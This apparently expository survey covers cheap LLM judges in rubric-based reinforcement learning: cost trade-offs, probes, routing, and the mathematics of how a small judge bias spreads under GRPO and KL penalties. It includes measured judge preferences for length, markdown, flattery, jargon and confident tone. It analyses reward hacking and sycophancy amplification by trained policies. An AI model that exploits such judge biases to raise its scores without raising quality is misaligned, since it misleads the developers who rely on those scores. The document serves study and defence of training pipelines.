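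The simplest way to reduce the cost of judging is to grade all criteria in one call. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects training. They used two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, to train two policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The larger gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies on four medical and scientific test sets. One call produced the better policy in only six of the 16 comparisons with separate calls.

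Most of the losses were small. On average, grading in one call lowered the policy's score by 1.2 points out of 100 with the 3-billion-parameter judge and by 0.4 with the 20-billion-parameter one. Many of the individual differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

The effect on the verdicts was more consistent. Zhang and colleagues checked them against a majority vote of three stronger models and found lower accuracy in seven of eight settings. Tied scores became more common in seven of the eight, and groups in which every answer tied, which provide no training signal in GRPO, became more common in all eight. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. With gpt-oss-20b, the loss seems acceptable for a bill four or five times smaller. The trade is worse with the smaller judge, because its calls are already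 cheap.

Developers can also save money by not asking the judge to explain its verdicts. Output accounts for 44% of the gpt-4o-mini bill in the worked example, and much of that output could be explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave an explanation before each verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. The verdict-only judges produced the better policy in eight comparisons and the worse one in seven, with one tie, so the explanations had no clear benefit.

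In 12 of 16 settings, the best policies came from judges that gave the verdict before explaining it. The explanation comes too late to influence the verdict, so any benefit must come from the different instructions or from chance. A developer could presumably keep those instructions but stop the judge after the verdict, saving the compute the explanation would use.

### Small judges and probes

Small models are cheap to run, but their written verdicts are often unreliable. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well Qwen3 models agreed with GPT-4o on whether science answers met given criteria. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. When the models wrote their verdicts, one with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.443 and one with 8 billion scored 0.609.

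The same 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.835 with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the internal values of one of the model's layers as input. After the model processes the prompt, the answer and one criterion, the probe estimates the probability that the answer meets the criterion. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. Judging is fast because the model doesn't generate any text.

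For their training experiment, Xie and colleagues fitted a probe to 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts, which cost about $2.43. At that rate, having GPT-4o judge every answer in the worked bill on ten criteria would cost about $5,900. They then used GRPO to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with either the probe or an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. Before training, the policy scored 0.232.

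| | 1.7B probe | 8B judge, written verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Total judge time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Duration of the run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Final score, graded by GPT-4o | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge used 10.7 times as much judge time, but its run took only 1.26 times as long. The judge calls ran in parallel, and both runs also spent time generating answers and updating the policy.

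The probe's higher final score is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's labels and graded the finished policies. The probe, unlike the other judge, had therefore learned the evaluator's standards. Xie and colleagues also trained policies with probes on models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and all three policies scored below 0.594. The two larger probes were more accurate on fixed answers than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Xie and colleagues suggest that these two probes trained worse policies because more of their scores lay at the end of the scale, which left GRPO fewer differences to learn from.

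The policy also improved in two tests that don't depend on GPT-4o. After training with the probe, the policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, and in a blind comparison members of the research team preferred its answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases. Neither test compared the probe with the 8-billion-parameter judge, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence that the probe produces a better policy. The probe's agreement with GPT-4o also fell to 0.741 on answers from two models that were not used to fit it. This could matter in training, because the policy's answers gradually become less like the ones used to fit the probe.

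### Strong judges for uncertain cases

Another option is to use a cheap scorer for most answers and call a strong judge when the cheap one is unsure. Xu and colleagues tested this with a reward model that compares two answers, without a rubric. An added layer estimates how unfamiliar each pair is:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair, Σ is a matrix computed from the training data, and λ sets the scale. The value of u is close to 1 for a pair that resembles the training data and grows as the resemblance weakens. When u is above a chosen threshold, DeepSeek-R1 makes the comparison instead. Xu and colleagues chose a measure of unfamiliarity because a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar answers but can't do much when two answers are about equally good.

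They tested the method on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons designed to expose judges that respond to style rather than content. As a control, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, least familiar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
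| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the strong judge the least familiar pairs was clearly better than sending it random ones, but it still had to judge many pairs to provide most of its benefit. The least familiar pairs also took longer to judge, so sending the least familiar 44% of pairs took 53% as long as sending all of them.

The gains in training were smaller. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 28.1% when trained with the reward model alone. It scored 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the least familiar 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it judged a similar number chosen at random. Differences this small could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues don't report a policy trained with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it isn't clear how much of the full benefit the method keeps.

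Comparing answers in pairs also takes many more comparisons as groups grow. Xu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, which makes six pairs, but 16 answers would make 120. Rubric scoring avoids this growth because the judge scores each answer separately. Routing could also work with rubric scores, but it would miss any bias in the scores that the cheap judge gives with high confidence to familiar kinds of answers.

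### The price of a reliable verdict

On computer-use tasks, expensive judges have a larger advantage on hard cases. Across the 1,019 recordings in OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human labels 89.7% of the time, and a judge that cost 1/42 as much scored about 3 points lower. On 284 hard cases, many of which annotators had disagreed on, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% and GPT-5.5, which cost $45 for the full set, scored 67.3%. The best judge that cost under $3 scored 57.0%.

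Accuracy on the hard cases can mislead, because about 70% of them are failures and a judge that rejected everything would match Claude Opus 4.8. The types of error are more informative. Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 57.0%, accepted 86% of the successful recordings but caught only 44% of the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 judged about 70% of each correctly. In training, a judge like Gemini-3-Flash would reward more than half of these hard failures as successes. Sun and colleagues trained two open judges that cost 30 to 60 times less than the frontier models and scored 60.2% and 62.7% on the hard cases, which closes part of the gap.

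The cost of using a frontier judge in reinforcement learning depends on the size of the run. Sun and colleagues consider such judges unaffordable because they expect millions of calls. At ten cents per recording, a million verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $100,000. Some runs are much smaller. Wan and colleagues trained on 8 tasks per step, with 8 attempts at each, for 75 steps, which makes 4,800 recordings. Claude Opus 4.8 could judge them all for about $470.

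Training on text usually involves far more answers, and a research project needs many runs. Yang and colleagues trained about 30 policies. At the prices in the worked bill, judging 30 runs would cost about $11,000 with gpt-4o-mini and $249,000 with claude-sonnet-4-6. They used gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and had claude-sonnet-4-6 check the policy every 20 steps. If each check covered 1,000 answers, the 30 checks in a run would add only about $270. A verdict from either judge costs less than a cent, but each run needs nearly a million verdicts for training and only 30,000 for the checks. Because of this cost, the training judge is usually weaker than the judge a researcher would trust.

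## Theory: why a small bias in the judge grows under training

A cheap training judge makes mistakes, and their effect on the policy depends mostly on whether they follow a pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y) = q(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

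Here q is the answer's true quality, B is the *bias*, or the points the judge adds or takes away for features that don't affect quality, and ε is *noise*, or error without any pattern.

A judge that only marks criteria as met or not met can still be biased. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 0.1 each, and the judge passes one borderline criterion 90% of the time when the answer has bullet points and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Bullet points then earn an average bonus of 0.05, written as d in the examples below.

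### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, four times the bonus. In a group of 16 answers, half of them bulleted, the difference between the two halves' average scores has a standard error of 0.1, so the bonus is hard to detect. But one step of the training run priced in the previous section has 1,536 answers, and if half have bullets, the standard error falls to about 0.01, a fifth of the bonus. Over hundreds of steps, the noise largely cancels out while the pushes toward bullets add up.

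When a judge scores an answer too high by chance, it rewards a single answer that the policy will probably never write again word for word. If the judge favors bullets, each bulleted answer strengthens the same habit, because bullets can appear in an answer to almost any prompt. This argument assumes that chance errors are unrelated from one answer to the next, so an error the judge repeats, such as misreading the same phrase every time, counts as a bias.

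Noise in the judge's scores still harms training. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses GRPO under the assumption that the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. If those errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer one standard deviation better than the average of its group of 16 still gets a negative advantage about 15% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the consequences when noise is the only flaw in the score. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average, this much extra quality:

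$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Noise makes training less efficient, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The effect of a bias is easiest to calculate for a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight b. Training maximises the average reward minus b times the divergence from the starting policy π₀. This objective can take another form:

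$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

The policy π* multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/b), then divides by Z, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term b log Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so π* is the best possible policy.

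Now suppose that a share p of the starting policy's answers have bullets, that bullets earn the bonus d, and that answers with and without them are equally good. The contribution of quality is then the same for both kinds of answer and cancels. Only the bonus changes the odds of seeing bullets:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{d/b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 5% of answers have bullets before training, a bonus of 0.05 with b = 0.01 multiplies the odds of bullets by e⁵, or about 148, and 89% of answers have them at the optimum. With b = 0.05, the same bonus multiplies the odds by e, and the share reaches 12.5%. The table gives the final share for other combinations of bonus and b, also starting from 5%.

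| Penalty weight b | Bonus 0.02 | Bonus 0.05 | Bonus 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 12.5% | 28% |
| 0.02 | 12.5% | 39% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |

Only the ratio of bonus to penalty matters. Multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight, b, by that factor (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, *Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). A developer who changes the reward scale from 0–1 to 0–10 and leaves b unchanged makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward.

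Without any penalty, even the smallest bonus for bullets would take their use to 100%. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that when several choices are equally good, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal policy abruptly from one to another. Adding a reward for randomness removes the jump but lowers the average reward somewhat. The jump can also be useful, since a small deliberate penalty for wordiness can make the policy choose the more concise of two otherwise tied answers.

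### What happens when the assumptions fail

The 89% figure assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real runs stop earlier, so 89% is the value that training moves toward, not a forecast for step 600.

It also assumes that bullets don't affect quality. The policy then improves its answers as much as it would under an unbiased judge, and also learns to use more bullets. This wouldn't count as reward hacking, because true quality still rises.

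Hacking becomes possible when the feature does some harm. If the judge adds 0.05 for bullets but they make an answer worse by 0.02, say by breaking up an argument, they still raise its score by 0.03. With b = 0.01, the share of answers with bullets rises from 5% to 51%, so about half of all answers lose 0.02 in quality. A harmful feature spreads as long as its bonus exceeds the harm that the judge detects.

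Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption about quality altogether. Their subject is the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief, but the formula holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/b) among the starting policy's answers with the feature, and m₀ the average among those without it. Then

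$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor p(1−p) is close to zero for a rare feature. With a bonus of 0.05 and b = 0.01, bullets that started at 0.1% instead of 5% would reach only 13%. A feature that the starting policy never produces can't spread, which is why Shapira and colleagues describe optimisation as amplifying biases without creating them.

The averages m₁ and m₀ give most of their weight to the highest scores, so a feature can spread even if it lowers the average score. Suppose plain answers always score 0.60, while answers with a dramatic opening score 0.80 one time in ten and 0.55 otherwise, for an average of 0.575. With a strong penalty (b = 0.5), the odds of a dramatic opening fall by about 4%. With a weaker penalty (b = 0.05), they rise almost sixfold, because training favours the rare answers that score 0.80. Comparing a judge's average scores with and without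 a feature would not reveal this risk.

### The effect of dividing by the group's spread

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can make an Optional criterion count as much as an Essential one, and it magnifies a small bias in the same way. Suppose four answers of equal quality are each worth 0.60, but the judge gives two of them an extra 0.05 for using bullets. The mean is then 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the bulleted answers get advantages of +1 and the plain ones get −1, just as they would if the bonus were only 0.001.

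The size of the bonus cancels out in larger groups too. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation for rewards of 0 or 1: if k of G answers earn the reward, it is √(k(G−k))/G. For a bonus of d it is d times as large. Dividing by it removes d, and each answer with the feature gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

If eight of 16 otherwise equal answers have bullets, each of the eight gets an advantage of +1. If only one has them, it gets +3.87. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare feature in the few groups where it appears.

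Differences in quality weaken the effect. Suppose the four answers have qualities of 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70, and one answer in each equal-quality pair uses bullets. The judge's scores are then 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The average advantage is +0.45 for the bulleted answers and −0.45 for the plain ones. It is +0.89 for the better answers and −0.89 for the worse ones, so quality has twice the influence of bullets. The next table repeats the calculation for other differences in quality, with the bonus fixed at 0.05.

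| Quality difference between the pairs | Average advantage of bulleted answers | Average advantage of better answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | no better answers |
| 0.02 | +0.93 | +0.37 |
| 0.05 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| 0.10 | +0.45 | +0.89 |
| 0.20 | +0.24 | +0.97 |
| 0.40 | +0.12 | +0.99 |

A bias therefore matters most when the answers in a group would otherwise score about the same. This is likely late in training, once the policy has learned what it can from the rubric on a prompt. In an earlier example, all 16 answers scored 0.74, so the policy stopped learning from that prompt. If the judge slightly favoured bullets, those answers would no longer tie, and the policy would go on learning to use bullets.

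Dividing rewards by their spread also weakens the KL penalty. If the spread is 0.1, the division has the same effect as multiplying b by 0.1, so a b of 0.05 acts like one of 0.005. The share of answers with bullets, which would have reached 12.5%, then moves toward 99.9%. These figures are rough, because the spread changes as the policy does.

Random noise in the judge's scores weakens the effect of the bias. If scores for equally good answers also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, bulleted answers in a large group average about +0.24 instead of +1. But the division magnifies the noise too. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards.

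### Tests of the cancellation

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the size of a small reward stops mattering. The policies were agents doing household tasks in a text simulation. They earned a large reward for success and a small one when a program confirmed that they had correctly predicted their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, all of them received the same main reward, so the advantages depended on minor terms such as the prediction reward.

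Wang varied the weight of the prediction reward tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. The largest advantages stayed about the same size, between 7 and 9. All three policies ended with success rates of 1% or less, even though agents trained this way became almost perfect at prediction. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the baseline's level. The experiment is good evidence for the algebra, but it comes from one researcher's preprint and did not use a language model as judge.

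The damage isn't always so severe. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a model recommends items and earns a reward based on how many of up to 40 people named the same item. When one person's vote is the only difference within a group, that vote produces the same advantage as an item all 40 people named. One training run with this reward diverged, but another that used a different model and controlled for length went well. The paper therefore treats the problem as a worst case.

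Some variants of GRPO avoid the cancellation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so in the group of four equally good answers the advantages would be +0.025 and −0.025. Groups with large differences in quality then dominate the update. Another option is to divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch of prompts. With either change, the bias still pushes the model toward bullets in proportion to the size of the bias.

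### Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation curve

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues measured this effect for reward models in 2022, before rubric rewards existed. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the scores from both the proxies and the larger model.

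True quality rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the change in true quality followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(D) = D\,(\alpha - \beta \log D)$$

For *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

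$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(D) = D\,(\alpha - \beta D)$$

In both formulas, α sets how much true quality the policy gains early on, and β sets how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks where log D = α/β − 1. It falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. Under best-of-n sampling, quality falls back to its starting level at twice the distance of the peak.

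Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so the better evidence for them is a prediction made in advance. They proposed the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality kept rising for longer. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve but didn't raise the true quality reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on training settings.

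The kind of noise analysed above only slows the rise, so it can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that have moved outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and training then produces answers so long that the extra length makes them worse. In the terms used above, the bonus for length stays the same while the harm from length grows.

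Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences in place of true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its proxy has learned from M comparisons. In their model, the gain in true quality grows at most in proportion to

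$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further brings no more true quality and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people, this form fitted the data well, but plain log M fitted almost as well.

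None of these studies used a judge with a rubric. A prompted judge wasn't trained on a known number of comparisons, and there are no published values of α and β for it. Quality may well rise and then fall in rubric training too, but the point at which it peaks has to be measured.

### Which features spread, and how soon

The formulas take the bonus and the feature's starting share as given. For a real judge, nobody has a complete list of the features that earn a bonus, and a policy may combine several of them. Removing one bonus can also shift the pressure to a related feature, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

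The formula for the optimum also doesn't show how quickly training approaches it. Shapira and colleagues' approximation for weak optimisation gives a rough estimate. When quality doesn't depend on a feature, the feature's share changes by about p(1−p)d/b, so a small amount of training changes a share of 5% about a fifth as much as a share of 50%. A feature could therefore stay rare for many steps and then spread quickly, but the approximation can't be used to predict at which step this will happen. Wang and colleagues studied the timing directly by planting known biases in a judge.

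Whether a feature is pure bias may also depend on the prompt. Numbered steps make resuscitation instructions easier to follow, but they would be out of place in a letter of condolence. An unbiased judge would teach a policy to number only the instructions, while a biased one might reward numbering in both. Either judge could therefore produce an overall rise in numbered lists across prompts. Telling them apart requires changing an answer's form while keeping its content fixed, then checking whether the score changes when it shouldn't.

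## Evidence from fixed answers: which surface features judges reward

A researcher can look for a judge's biases without training anything, for example by writing three tips for removing a coffee stain as a sentence and as a numbered list, then having the judge compare the two. If the judge repeatedly prefers the list, it is rewarding the list format.

### How the tests work

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which had a given surface feature. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the one without. A judge that picks the formatted answer 88% of the time and the plain one 12% scores +0.76, as does a judge that picks the formatted answer 76% of the time and calls the rest ties. These pairs reveal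 even a slight preference because the answers don't differ in content. A judge used in GRPO is in much the same position whenever the answers in a group are about equally good.

A harder test gives the feature to the worse answer. *BabelJudge* (2026) lengthens an answer by repeating its own sentences, so a judge that prefers the longer version is rewarding redundancy. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For features such as a confident tone, a language model rewrote the better answer to remove the feature and the worse answer to add it. The *flip rate* is the share of the judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. A feature can flip a verdict only if the judge's preference for it outweighs the difference in quality the judge perceives.

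Rewriting can accidentally change an answer's content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had a model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, so that both versions contain traces of the model's rewriting. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro check most of the altered pairs and discarded those in which it no longer preferred the better answer. This removes faulty edits, but it also removes pairs in which the feature led Gemini-2.5-Pro to prefer the worse answer, so the remaining pairs may understate the bias.

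The alternative to editing is to collect ordinary answers and fit a regression that predicts the verdict from their features. In a simple version for length, P is the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to a competitor's, and ΔL is the difference in length:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + \beta\,\Delta L$$

Here θ is the model's strength at equal length and β is the effect of length. If a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its log-odds are 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of that, the model would win only about 53% of comparisons at equal length. The weakness of this method is that longer answers often contain more content, so removing credit for length also removes credit for that content.

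Asking a judge the same question several times doesn't reveal its biases. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most biased of the 21 by an answer's position in the prompt.

Editing and regression on fixed answers can identify the features a judge would reward, but only a training run can show which of them the policy picks up. A judge that always prefers bullets when answers are otherwise equal might add 0.001 points for them or 0.1, and how much they spread during training also depends on how the policy tends to write at the start.

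### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues sort judges' biases into four groups. The largest covers superficial quality: length, attractive formatting, cited authorities, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone and needless specifics. Two biases come from the context, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. One concerns the order of the answers, and the last two concern statements of gender or race. Most of the features in their benchmark occur in ordinary answers, though people can also craft text to deceive a judge.

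The table gives the flip rates of seven general-purpose models for five of the biases. The last column, calculated from the published counts of flips, shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell over all twelve tests.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Cited authority | Flattery | Fall in accuracy, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 28.2% | 39.7% | 21.5 |
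| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% | 20.9% | 27.6% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 26.9% | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.6% | 9.2% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 4.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 11.9% | 2.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 8.1% | 2.1 |

The flip rates make strong judges look more biased than they are. After the changes, 384 of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, so much of the difference was probably ordinary inconsistency. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and only 118 wrong ones became correct, so the changes clearly pushed it toward wrong verdicts. The two small Qwen models also lost far more correct verdicts than they gained. This matters for training because developers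 tend to choose small judges for their low price.

Some of the twelve tests, such as the test for answer order, apply only when a judge compares two answers. The gender and race results are hard to interpret because the test adds a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer, and a judge might mark that answer down for including an off-topic sentence.

### Length

Length was one of the first biases researchers found in judges. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two comparably good answers, which favoured wordy models in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. In 2024, AlpacaEval's developers introduced a length-controlled win rate, which they calculate by fitting a regression and removing the length term. The corrected ranking was harder to manipulate with wordy answers and agreed better with Chatbot Arena,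 where people vote on models' answers.

Recent measurements of judges' sensitivity to length seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict, and found a correlation below 0.011 for each of their 21 judges. A correlation of that size explains about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. They conclude that sensitivity to length is now much less of a practical concern.

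Soumik padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length with elaboration that added no new facts. Three of the five judges preferred the padded versions, with scores of +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter versions at −0.12.

The two studies share several judges, so the choice of judges can't explain the difference. Llama 3.3 70B has a correlation of 0.0011 in the first study and the strongest preference for padding in the second. The choice of answers is a more likely explanation, because Norman and colleagues compared answers written by different models, and these differ in accuracy, tone and much else besides length. If longer answers usually contain more, even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation, so a correlation near zero is odd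 and may result from opposing effects that cancel out. Norman and colleagues also warn that they used only one judging prompt and switched off the models' reasoning.

The padded pairs are probably the better guide for training, because the answers in a GRPO group often differ less in content than answers from two different models. Zhou and colleagues' figures also support this, since length produced the highest flip rate of the five features for five of the seven judges in the table.

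Judges may still take content into account. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was better. All five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that looked only at length would do the same, but the models differ when these results are compared with those from the padded pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded length only when it added content, while Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models rewarded it either way.

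### Lists, bold type and headings

Soumik's largest effect came from markdown, the code that chat models use for headings, bold type and bullet points. The judges saw the same content in markdown and in plain prose, with the order of the two versions balanced. The effect in favor of markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The markdown effect was larger than the effect of padding in either direction for every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, for which the two were about equal.

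Formatted answers can be easier to read, so a preference for markdown might be justified. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the model judges and 53% for GPT-4o. With only 60 human choices, the 57% could easily be off by a dozen points, so the gap is convincing for the judges near the top of the range but uncertain for the one at 73%.

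Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people liked lists much more than this. They took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena and compared answers in prose with the same answers as lists. The models they tested, a mixture of reward models and prompted judges, preferred the lists 89.5% of the time. Three people also judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority on about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature in the study, so people must have preferred most of the lists too.

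The difference may come from the questions, since a list suits a short factual question, such as one about the benefits of exercise, better than it suits an argument. The formatting may also matter, because Soumik's versions used markdown in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that preferences for lists and emojis are widespread among models trained on preference data, and that alignment training easily amplifies them.

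### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

The same study tested flattery on 100 questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The flattering version of each answer agreed with the user and praised the question. Three prompted judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This is one of the clearest cases of judges rewarding a feature that people don't.

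The jargon test replaced ordinary words with technical ones, so that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of keeping blood pressure healthy. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs. They also disagreed with it on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness, which the study defines as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces abdominal fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one lists weight, health and well-being without saying how exercise affects them. Prompted judges also differed strongly from humans on vagueness.

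Vagueness isn't purely a surface feature, because the vague answer tells the reader less. But a passing remark can meet a criterion that only requires a topic to be mentioned, such as "mentions the effect on weight", so a rubric full of such criteria might favour the vague answer even with an accurate judge.

### Confident tone and cited authority

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark pairs a worse answer that uses words like "undoubtedly" with a better answer that doesn't. The confident tone flipped 35.3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts and 17.7% of Qwen3-8B's. The test can't show whether the judge rewarded the confidence or penalized any tentativeness in the better answer.

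*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests the effects of confidence and hedging separately by adding phrases to plain answers. When a correct answer gained a phrase such as "I am confident that", none of the five judges became more likely to accept it, and most became slightly less likely. Hedges had much larger effects. Much of the apparent reward for confidence may therefore be a penalty for uncertainty.

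References to an authority had less effect on strong judges, with flip rates of 3.1% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet and 5.6% for o4-mini, than on small ones, with 12.9% for Qwen3-8B and 20.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The references could be invented. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, that supports a false claim about decimals. A judge that can't look anything up can't confirm that a source exists, although it can still notice that the claim is wrong.

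### Hedges and disclaimers

The study of uncertainty used three versions of each of 2,000 answers to factual questions: plain, with an expression of certainty, and with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judge received the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. This task is close to judging a single rubric criterion. The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

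| Judge | Plain | With expression of certainty | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

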